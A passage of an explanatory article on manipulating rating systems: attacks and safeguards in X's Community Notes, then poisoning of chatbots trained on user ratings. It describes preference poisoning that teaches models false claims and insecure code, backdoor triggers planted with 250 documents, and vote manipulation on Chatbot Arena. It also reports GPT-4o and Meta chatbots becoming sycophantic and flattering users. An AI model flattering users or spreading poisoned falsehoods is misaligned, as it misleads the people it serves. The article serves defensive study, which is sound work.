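When only group B votes, many different lines fit the votes equally well. X's method chooses among them by penalising large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for quality as for viewpoint. More than half of the support is therefore attributed to viewpoint, and the quality score stays below 0.30 no matter how many more group B accounts vote.

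The penalties also lower the scores of notes with few ratings, so six ratings would not be enough in practice. The first three rows do not include this effect.

### Blocking a note takes only one side

A group can use the same arithmetic to keep a note off the site. Suppose 20 people in group A and 500 in group B rate a note helpful, which gives it a quality of 0.66. If 22 accounts that look like members of group A then rate it "not helpful", they lower group A's average and the quality falls just below 0.40, though they would lose a majority vote by 520 to 22.

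Selvam and colleagues found a similar weakness in recorded data. A handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold, at least in the core model. X adds a small margin, so some displayed notes lose their status only when their quality drops below 0.39. With that margin, the attacker in the example would need 24 accounts instead of 22.

X also lets raters attach reasons to their ratings, such as a complaint that a note gives no reliable source. If a note collects many of these critical tags, it needs a quality of 0.50 instead of 0.40. This protects readers from badly sourced notes, but it also gives a group another way to block a note.

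### Newcomers look neutral

The model starts each new account's viewpoint near zero and adjusts it as the account rates more notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that newcomers therefore look like neutral evaluators, whose ratings have the most effect on quality. In the last row of the table, 60 newcomers at zero could raise the quality to almost 0.66, because the viewpoint term explains none of their support, while 60 established supporters from group B could raise it only to 0.29.

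X requires contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. This slows down anyone creating accounts to use as contributors, but it has less effect on someone who buys or hijacks old ones.

Once the model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, it also gives every rater the same influence on a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues propose a weight, *ρ*ᵤ, for each rater:

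rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *ρ*ᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The model estimates *ρ*ᵤ from how closely the rater's past ratings followed the quality of the notes. Goyal and colleagues explain that a score based on consistency would instead treat a partisan who always supports one side as reliable, because that person's ratings are very predictable. Dawid and Skene's method has a related problem, because people can agree with the majority for political reasons.

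Suppose 60 accounts call a bad note helpful and 40 honest raters call it unhelpful, and everyone has a viewpoint of zero. With equal weights, the note's quality is 0.26. If the 60 accounts have a weight of 0.2 because their earlier ratings had little to do with quality, and the honest raters have a weight of 1, the quality falls to −0.13.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million recorded ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so accuracy here means agreement with other estimates. Simulated attacks added to the recorded ratings moved their targets' scores substantially less than under the standard model.

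These results support giving less weight to people who rate carelessly, but doing so doesn't protect against accounts that earn trust in order to abuse it. If the 60 accounts have rated other notes well, they also have a weight of about 1, and the quality goes back to 0.26.

### Dropping raters who contradict the outcome

X uses raters' records mainly to decide whom to exclude. Its *helpfulness filter* compares each contributor's ratings with the status that the notes received. If fewer than two thirds of the ratings match, X runs the model again without that contributor's ratings.

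According to X's 2024 documentation, a rating normally affects a contributor's record only if it came before the note first received a status, so contributors can't repair a bad record by agreeing with results that are already public. The rule has the same purpose as rewarding the first people to report a spam campaign.

The filter catches people who often contradict the outcome, but an account can lie selectively and stay within the limit. Suppose a contributor has rated 30 notes, of which 20 were eventually given the status unhelpful and 10 helpful. If he rates the unhelpful ones correctly and votes down every helpful one, 20 of his 30 ratings match the outcome, and that two-thirds share is enough to keep him within the limit.

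The outcomes depend on the ratings. If enough people vote down a helpful note, it is never labelled "helpful", so their false ratings don't contradict the outcome. Some honest people who supported the note may then look unreliable instead.

### A simulated collapse at 12%

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how vulnerable the system is by feeding simulated ratings into X's public code. Because they used a simulation, they knew the true quality of every note. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. The simulated raters followed the same assumptions as X's model, which should have made the model's task easier.

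The simulation published a note if its estimated quality was above 0.40 and its viewpoint was not too extreme. Truong and colleagues reported two main error rates. *Suppression* is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and *pollution* is the share of published notes that are truly unhelpful.

With honest raters, the results depended heavily on the number of ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution 7.0%. With realistic numbers of ratings, both were between 30% and 40% in the baseline case. Suppression rose above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised. The algorithm rarely published more than 20% of the unhelpful notes, but most of what it published could still be unhelpful because it published so few helpful ones.

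Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but voted down notes they thought good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, suppression and pollution both reached 100%, so every published note was unhelpful. When the bad raters did it only about 70% of the time, the collapse required more than 20% of raters. These raters behaved alike but did not share specific targets, so they were not coordinated accounts in the usual sense.

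In another experiment, the bad raters targeted only helpful notes that leaned one way. The algorithm suppressed all of those notes when about 20% of raters took part. The share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to 1%, while notes that leaned the other way were largely unaffected. An attacker can therefore distort what X publishes on one side of an argument without visibly breaking the system.

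Coordinated accounts can suppress notes more easily when the public is polarised. Truong and colleagues varied how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side. Depending on the combination, coordinated accounts needed to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The filter worked well when bad raters were scarce but failed once they made up about 12% of raters. Above that share, they shifted the outcomes enough that their own ratings matched the outcomes. When the bad raters chose targets from one side, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even at shares where it still caught many of the bad raters. Turning the filter off made little difference to the error rates. Dawid and Skene's method failed in the same way with the four colluders.

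The 12% is a share of all raters. X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be 138,000 accounts. Many of those people had probably stopped rating, so fewer active accounts might be enough. Even so, an attack of that size fits a large political movement or a well-funded operation better than a single spammer. The 12% figure also rests on one simulated dataset per combination of settings, whereas Truong and colleagues averaged 100 datasets for the 20% figure.

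Truong and colleagues mention only two of X's protections, the helpfulness filter and the limits on a note's quality and viewpoint. They don't mention X's detector for correlated raters, its recalculation without the most active people, or its minimum level of support from each side. Their results therefore show that the core model and its filter can fail, but not that the full production system would collapse at 12%.

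One suggested way to detect an attack is to watch for a sudden drop in the number of published notes that lean one way. An operator would need a way to judge a note's lean without relying on the model, because an attack also makes the model's estimates less accurate.

### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite aim, getting a poor note published. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth had been an intern on the team. They know the production system well but have a stake in its reputation.

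The model learns a contributor's viewpoint only from their past ratings, so an attacker who controls several accounts can give them histories that look like those of people who disagree. If these accounts later support the same note, the model counts this as agreement between opposed groups.

Selvam and colleagues checked whether this was feasible by adding 100 simulated accounts to recorded data. Each account had rated 100 earlier notes. The accounts ended up with viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, a large part of the range found among real contributors.

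They then calculated how many extra ratings each note less than two weeks old would have needed to pass 0.40. They left out older notes because X locks a note's status after two weeks. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with quality below | Added accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
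| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes not yet helpful) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the attacker's accounts can have any viewpoint found among real users. For the narrower range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure is 7.0%. An attacker is also limited in which notes he can get published. None of the notes that contributors had clearly rejected could pass with fewer than ten added ratings. The easiest targets were notes that already had a fair amount of support, and notes with many ratings were harder to influence.

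The calculation also showed that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's quality. A low rating at one end of the straight line can tilt it so that its height at zero goes up. Selvam and colleagues call this arguably undesirable, and it means an operator can't assume every hostile-looking rating was meant to do harm.

All of this work used recorded ratings and X's public code, and none of it manipulated live notes. It tested the core model without X's other safeguards, so the percentages overestimate how many notes an attacker could have pushed past the whole system with so few ratings. But the calculation added the best single rating at each step and did not search for the best combination, which may have made the percentages too low.

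### What the other safeguards add

X checks the model's results in several ways before it shows a note. One check, *correlated-rater detection*, looks for groups of contributors with unusual patterns of activity, as other platforms look for clusters of accounts that vote alike. X can drop those contributors' ratings, or recalculate the notes' scores without them to see which scores change a lot.

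Checking for accounts that repeatedly support the same notes is the safeguard that best fits this attack, because those accounts stand out whatever viewpoints they appear to have.

X also recalculates each note's quality score without the most active 0.1% of raters. With 1.15 million raters, that would leave out about 1,150 accounts. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings before X shows it. This check prevents a few very active raters from deciding which notes appear, but it would miss accounts that rate only enough notes to be assigned a viewpoint. It therefore mainly affects attackers who use the same accounts repeatedly.

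Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale. It prevents 60 accounts from group B from publishing a note by themselves, however the model scores it. It does little against accounts that appear to come from both sides, since an attacker with ten of them can easily supply four from each. Selvam and colleagues estimate that the rule adds at most a few ratings to the number this attack needs.

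X has a further advantage because many more people see and rate a note after it is published. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how the algorithm keeps updating a note's status, so a displayed note can lose its place and later regain it. A poor note that a few accounts pushed over the threshold may therefore not stay up for long. But most people who see a post see it early, so a false note can do much of its damage before anyone corrects it.

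Most of these checks can only stop or delay a note, so they can't help a good note that false ratings have kept below 0.40, which is the attack Truong and colleagues simulated. Correlated-rater detection is the exception, because dropping the false ratings could let the note recover. It would probably detect little in the simulated attack by independent bad raters, who shared a habit but rated notes largely at random.

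### Comparing a score with ratings that X asked for

To support a note, an attacker has to be able to rate it, and X normally lets any contributor rate any note. Selvam and colleagues therefore considered letting only a random group of contributors rate each note. That would make it much harder for an attacker's accounts to take part, but it would also throw away most honest ratings and leave more posts without a note.

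X found a way to keep the honest ratings with a new check, *population sample filtering*, which calculates a note's quality a second time using only ratings that X solicited. If the two results differ by too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful. X already asks contributors to rate certain notes. Its 2024 documentation describes alerts and a "Needs Your Help" tab that direct them to notes on recent posts likely to reach many people.

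Suppose ten accounts find a note themselves and raise its quality score from 0.24 to 0.42. If the contributors X asked to rate the note still put it at 0.22, the difference is 0.20. A limit of 0.10, for example, would keep the note hidden. Selvam and colleagues describe the check but don't give the actual limit.

As with reCAPTCHA, an attacker can't rely on reaching the item he wants to change. The check also depends on a provenance record of which ratings X asked for.

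Like most of X's other safeguards, the check only blocks notes. If false "not helpful" ratings have kept a good note hidden, a high score among solicited raters doesn't make it visible, at least as Selvam and colleagues describe the rule. A platform could also use the comparison to find such notes and send them to more raters or to a reviewer.

### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

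cost = *c*ₘ + *n*ᵥ × *n*ₐ × *c*ₐ + *n*ᵥ × *c*ᵥ,

where *c*ₘ is the cost of the computing, *n*ᵥ is the number of ratings the attack needs, and *n*ₐ is the number of accounts the attacker must hold to cast one of them. The other two terms are the price of keeping an account, *c*ₐ, and the price of casting a rating, *c*ᵥ.

They put the computing at about nothing. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone number. A rating costs about $0.05, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. If any account can rate any note, ten ratings cost

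10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

If only a random 1% of accounts may count, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for each rating, and the cost becomes

10 × 100 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $3,000.50.

Almost all of an attacker's money is spent on accounts, so measures that slow down rating, such as CAPTCHAs, would annoy honest people without adding much to the cost of an attack. A stricter identity check would make accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude some genuine contributors.

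The formula leaves out the cost of building the accounts' rating histories. In the simulation, each account had rated 100 notes, which would cost $5 per account at the same wage. Including this cost raises the total from $30.50 to about $80 without the check, and from $3,000 to about $8,000 with it. Software could do much of the rating more cheaply, though X offers no public tool for submitting ratings automatically.

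An attacker with 1,000 accounts would also need some luck, because a 1% draw would pick ten of them on average but fewer than ten 46% of the time. For a 95% chance of getting at least ten, the attacker would need about 1,570 accounts, which would cost $4,700 a month.

An attacker could spread the cost of the accounts over many notes. If 1,000 accounts helped publish 30 notes in a month, each note would cost about $100, plus the cost of the ratings. But reusing the accounts would make correlated-rater detection more likely to find them.

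A price of a few thousand dollars would discourage someone with a personal grudge, but it would be a small expense for a government, or for a company that stands to lose more from an accurate note about its product. The check therefore makes attacks on X more expensive, but some attackers could still afford them.

The hundredfold increase also depends on contributors being picked at random, but some solicited ratings come from contributors who chose to open a tab. Selvam and colleagues use 1% as an example and don't say what share of contributors X asks about a typical note. If X asks a larger share, or asks some accounts much more often than others, the real increase could be well below a hundredfold.

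X put the check into production before the paper appeared, but Selvam and colleagues report no live measurements of its effect, such as how many notes it has blocked, how many of those were good, or how much longer honest notes now wait. The delay matters because published notes already took 26 hours on average to appear, according to a study that Truong and colleagues cite.

### Changes at X, Meta and TikTok

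X now also lets AI systems write notes. Over seven months, contributors approved 88.8% of the AI-written notes that reached a verdict, compared with 68.5% of the human-written ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Most notes of both kinds never got enough ratings for a verdict. If AI writers add notes faster than X recruits raters, each note will get fewer ratings and be easier to manipulate. X could avoid this by directing contributors to a smaller number of promising notes.

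Meta has adopted a similar rule. Its *Community Notes* explains that the company publishes a note only if people who disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. If the tests go well, it will consider publishing notes there and moving away from professional fact-checkers, as it has already done in the United States.

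In 2018, Facebook's trust score relied on fact-checkers' decisions. If Meta replaces those decisions with notes that its users approve, it loses a source of reviewed outcomes that coordinated accounts can't vote on.

TikTok runs a similar programme called Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Truong and colleagues could test only X's system, because neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to its data or algorithm. Selvam and colleagues now list Meta's algorithm among the publicly disclosed ones that use the same kind of model, but their experiments also use only X's ratings. They report the solicited-ratings check only for X, so it isn't clear whether accounts with manufactured viewpoints would face a similar obstacle on Meta's platforms or TikTok.

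### When there are no opposed groups

Bridging depends on a stable division among the people who vote. Such divisions exist in politics but mostly not in spam, where people disagree about newsletters but don't form two camps that consistently take opposite sides.

If everyone has a viewpoint near zero, the last term of the model disappears and only a count of votes remains. With X's average values, a message would need about 74% support to pass 0.40. In the example, the 60 false "not spam" votes against 40 honest reports would score 0.26 and fail. But against the same 40 reports, the spammer could pass with 114 accounts, without making any of them look opposed.

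A platform might add more viewpoint scales to capture other kinds of disagreement. Selvam and colleagues warn that the model may then look for agreement across divisions that don't matter, such as taste in humour or writing style. Goyal and colleagues add that most people rate very few notes, so the estimates would become less reliable with each added scale.

Requiring agreement is difficult on political subjects because real groups often disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, along with data on political ideology in 13 countries. They found that Community Notes does too little about the most divisive posts. An accurate note that one side rejects stays hidden even if nobody has manipulated its ratings.

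In X's data from January 2025, 7.9% of notes had "helpful" status, 4.0% had "not helpful" status, and 88.1% needed more ratings. A model trained only on notes with a verdict would see few examples of the most disputed subjects. An operator training on this data should leave notes that need more ratings unlabeled, as with unreviewed posts, and use a note's status only after X locks it at two weeks.

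## Do these defences work for chatbots trained on user ratings?

X can look for agreement between opposed groups because many people rate the same note. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, and often nobody else sees it. The operator can use that person's thumbs up or thumbs down to train the next version of the model. If the rating is false, the operator may have no other rating of the same answer to compare it with.

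An attacker has more control over a chatbot than over a spam filter, because he writes the prompt and can steer the chatbot towards the answer he wants to reward. Many ratings also have no correct value that a reviewer could check. For example, two honest people can disagree about whether a cover letter is too formal.

### From a thumb to a training signal

A chatbot's language model picks each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Training on ratings makes the model more likely to give answers like those users approved and less likely to give answers like those they rejected.

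Some operators do this through a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score answers as people would. It typically learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one answer as better. If it gives answers A and B the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. During *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An operator can also train a model to predict whether a user will press thumbs up, and add that prediction to the score. Either way, false ratings can affect the scores of many answers that no user has rated.

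Other methods train the chatbot on the ratings directly. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) works with single thumbs. For each rated answer, it reduces

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × *β* × (*r* − *z*)),

where *f* is 1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. Here *r* compares how probable the answer is under the new model and under the original one, as the logarithm of their ratio. The term *z* measures how far the new model has drifted overall, *β* sets the sensitivity, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. After a thumbs up, the loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) works with pairs and widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

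### Teaching a model a false claim

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. This works best when the model is about equally likely to give either statement, because the attacker can't reward a false statement that never appears, and training can change little if it already appears every time.

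The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a freely available seven-billion-parameter model, and simulated logs of user feedback. Training sets usually had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. Hillel and colleagues then asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's instructions. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between the false claim and a sound answer.

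| Test after training with KTO | Poisoned examples | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100, with 10,000 ordinary ones | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
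| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False claims, open-ended | 10% to 40% of up to 5,000 | The model went back to its original answers |
| False claims, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from attacks that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Random guessing would score 50% on a two-option test, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the false claim but didn't favour it. The false-news result is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline about a third of the time before the attack.

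The attack on factual claims was weak on open questions, which are most of what users ask. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model repeated the false claims in only 16% of its answers. The attack worked better with insecure code, where the attacker wanted the model to switch off a check that a website is genuine. The model had already learned this pattern from ordinary code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than making a model contradict something it has learned.

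The attack also looked weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers, but don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. Either way, it is far below the 51% to 65% in the equivalent KTO test, though they describe the two effects as comparable.

Hillel and colleagues checked separately that models would produce the false statement on request. Zephyr did so 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B about 47%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 43%. Nobody trained GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that a user could get it to produce a false statement to rate. The researchers did not poison a commercial system or test any defence. Their experiments show that poisoned ratings can change what a small model claims, but they do not show how many ratings an attacker would need against a live service that filters its data.

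The attack barely changed the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge. As with spam filters, checking overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a targeted attack.

### Why 250 documents are not 250 ratings

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for poisoned documents in much larger experiments. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid documents in the training text that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

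Every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage in which models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there either.

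These results don't mean that 250 false ratings would corrupt a chatbot of any size. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' study writes whole documents, while a rater can only approve or reject text that the model produced. Those documents also train the model to react to a rare phrase that hardly ever appears in clean text, so very little of the training data counteracts them. An attacker who wants a false answer to an ordinary question has to outweigh everything else in the training data on that subject, which may be why the open-ended attacks on facts did so badly.

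Honest users may also rate answers to the same question. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the 73% result occurred because most clean ratings are unrelated to the false claim and so can't cancel it. By the same reasoning, honest ratings on the attacked subject should help, though the experiments didn't test this. If they do help, an obscure subject would be easier to poison than a popular one.

Neither study shows that such attacks survive everything a company does before release. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their attacks. They did not test whether poison planted at the start survives realistic safety training.

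### Ratings that did harm without an attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The company believed that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

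A small invented example shows how the weight matters. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the prediction of a thumbs up gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the operator multiplies the second signal by *w* and adds it to the first, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*,

which is true for any *w* above 0.5. Every user in this example rates honestly. Trust scores would not help, because no reporter is less reliable than the others, and neither would a cap on each user's ratings.

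OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. It tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the user results. A trial that measures thumbs ratings can't show that those ratings reward the wrong thing, so an operator needs at least one test that doesn't depend on them.

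OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said the company was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce the reward for flattery. It might also slow an attack, because an attacker would have to keep accounts active for longer, but OpenAI did not present the change as a defence against false ratings.

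*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports similar problems with thumbs ratings. The researchers found that users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a useful question, only after it gave the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, and a model trained on those ratings learned to flatter.

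Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. This is the company's own account and concerns quality rather than attacks, but it gives operators a reason to limit the weight of user ratings even if they don't expect to be attacked.

### The price of moving a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, provides clearer evidence of what defences against false ratings would cost an attacker. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. It uses the votes to rank models, not to train them, but an attacker faces many of the same obstacles.

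Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that hiding models' names from voters gave little protection. They could identify a chosen model with over 95% accuracy from simple counts of the words in an answer. An attacker can therefore ask questions until the target model appears, and vote only then. The researchers only simulated their attacks, using recorded votes, and Chatbot Arena told them it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings.

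In those simulations, moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to hold about 45,000 conversations to cast them because the site chose the models at random. Random selection therefore slows the attack even when the attacker can tell which model is which. An account that votes in fewer than one conversation in 60 might also attract attention.

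Huang and colleagues estimate the cost as

cost = (*N* / *m*) × *c*ₐ + *N* × *c*ᵥ + *c*ₜ,

with *N* / *m* rounded up. *N* is the number of actions, *m* the number each account may take, *c*ₐ the price of an account, *c*ᵥ the price of one action and *c*ₜ the cost of learning to recognise the target model. They put the last of these at $440. Without any defence, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the whole attack costs about $440.

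| Defence | Extra cost of taking second place to first |
|---|---|
| Login, 100 conversations per account, accounts at ten cents | $45 |
| The same, accounts at five dollars | $2,250 |
| A new prompt for each vote, at $2.20 | about $1,500 |
| A new prompt for each conversation, at $2.20 | $99,000 |

The $2.20 is Huang and colleagues' estimate. The limit of 100 conversations and the account prices are illustrative. New prompts are expensive because the attacker has to learn how each model responds to them. The cost depends heavily on whether the site counts a prompt as used when the visitor doesn't vote. A company promoting its own model might avoid most of the expense by hiding a recognisable pattern in the model's answers.

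Huang and colleagues also tested a detection method that calculates how likely an honest visitor would be to cast the same series of votes as a given account, and flags the account if the series is too improbable. This caught attackers whose votes were random whenever their target model was absent. Attackers who copied the public ranking for those votes easily avoided detection. Adding random errors to the published scores exposed them, but made the leaderboard less accurate.

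At the time of the study, Chatbot Arena had protection against bots, limits on how often visitors could vote and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The $440 cost is therefore for attacking a site with no such protections. Huang and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to stop an attacker who could hire enough people to vote.

### Caps and trust scores

In the earlier example, a cap of five labels per account meant that an attacker with 60 accounts needed 2,400 to regain his original share of the training data. For a chatbot, the cap protects less if the number of false ratings matters more than their share. An attacker would need only 40 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' main tests, and 20 to submit the 100 in the diluted test. At five dollars an account, those would cost $200 and $100. The cost would stay the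 same even if the service collected ten times as many honest ratings.

These figures apply to a live service only if the result for small models does too, which nobody has shown. They are still a reason to cap the number of ratings on one narrow subject as well as the number from one user. Nie and colleagues describe similar measures at Meta, which removed prompts that were too close in meaning to others and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations in the training sample, to keep the data varied. The limit on similar prompts would probably do more against an attack, because 3% of a sample of 100,000 conversations is still 3,000.

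An attacker can easily reword his prompts. Hillel and colleagues used several wordings of their instructions, and the attack worked at least as well as it did with a single wording. But his prompts have to resemble the question he wants to influence, so a filter that compares meanings could still group them. If he supplied 200 of the 250 ratings on a subject and the platform kept only ten, chosen at random, about eight would be his, far fewer than any number that Hillel and colleagues found to work.

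Trust scores depend on evidence of which past ratings were right, and a chatbot provides little. A second opinion can be noisy, even from a trained annotator. Nie and colleagues had three trained annotators compare the same pairs of answers, and tested reward models before and after training on these comparisons. The accuracy of one type of reward model stayed at about 59% to 60% when measured against one annotator's choices, but rose from 67% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. One annotator's choices were too unreliable to show that training had helped, so they would also be weak evidence against a user who disagreed.

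Suppose an annotator agrees with an honest user 65% of the time, and with someone who rates at random 50% of the time. To catch four out of five random raters while wrongly flagging 5% of honest users, the platform would have to check about 65 ratings from each account, which is more than most people will ever submit. An attacker who rates honestly except on one subject would agree with the annotators nearly as often as an honest user does.

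The platform could make the check easier by occasionally showing users two answers, one of them clearly worse, much as reCAPTCHA included words whose correct reading was already known, but a patient attacker would pass that test too.

### Filters that read the prompt

A chatbot operator can see part of an attacker's method in the prompts, which is evidence that a spam filter usually lacks. The simplest way to use it would be to ignore a thumbs up when the answer merely repeats a claim from the prompt. But this would also discard many useful ratings, because people often ask chatbots to edit, translate or summarise text that they paste in.

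A more selective filter could remove the special instructions, ask the model the plain question several times, and discard the rating if the model almost never gives the rated answer. This would catch a claim about an invented animal. It would miss insecure code if the model already writes some, and it would discard ratings of good answers that the model rarely gives, which are among the most valuable ratings. Hillel and colleagues tested neither filter.

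A reviewer who reads the whole conversation might also find nothing wrong. The user asked for one of two statements at random, the chatbot gave the false one, and the user approved. The thumbs up is reasonable in that context, and does harm only because training makes the chatbot more likely to repeat the false statement in conversations where nobody asked for it. Like the junk mail full of ordinary words that ruined a spam filter, these examples can be harmful even when they are correctly labelled.

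Other filters use the reward model's internal activity. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of safety-related answers. With a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, they found 32 features related to safety. They used these to score how strongly each pair teaches safe behaviour. Reversing the labels on a small number of the highest-scoring pairs made the reward model much less safe but hardly affected its judgement of ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs made it safer.

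Attackers and defenders can therefore use the same score. Shi and colleagues knew their concern was safety, so they could look for features related to it. An operator who doesn't know which subject an attacker has chosen can't pick the features in advance. A false report about a company's shares, for example, might not affect any of the 32 features. The filter also depends on a reward model trained on the same data it is used to inspect. Dey and Islam's tests with images showed how badly a check can perform when it relies on a model trained on poisoned labels.

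Filtering is harder still when the attacker supplies more than a rating. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies models that accept images, and poisons the images while leaving the preferences unchanged. Standard geometric changes to the images did not consistently remove the threat, and filters that compared the model's internal representations had trouble telling poisoned examples from clean ones. This attack is more like planting documents than giving false ratings, but a chatbot that trains on users' ratings and uploaded pictures would face both poisoned images and false ratings.

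### Training that expects some false preferences

An operator can also allow for errors during training. The simplest way works like gold loss correction, but with a single error rate for all preferences, and it suits people who sometimes press the wrong button. As with the spam campaign, an average error rate is no help against a coordinated attack, and here it can make matters slightly worse. If false ratings give the attacker's answer 60% of the votes on one question, and the operator assumes that 5% of all preferences are the wrong way round, the correction raises the answer's estimated support to

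(0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.61.

A higher assumed error rate would increase the effect.

Methods that reduce the influence of surprising examples might ignore the first few false ratings, but once the model has partly learned the false claim, further false ratings no longer look surprising. Robust training of this kind also assumes that someone mislabelled an existing pair of responses, whereas the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study creates the pair himself. Researchers have begun to treat labelling errors as deliberate, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). A convincing test for a live chatbot would involve concentrating false preferences on one subject and then asking the chatbot open questions about it.

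### Keeping ratings out of the main reward

The most promising defence is to limit the influence of users' ratings. Meta based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences and used predicted thumbs ratings only to help rank candidate answers for a separate set of training examples. The chatbot writes several answers to a real prompt, the system scores them, and the better ones become examples for the next version. False ratings can then change which candidate wins, but they can't add a claim that the chatbot never produces.

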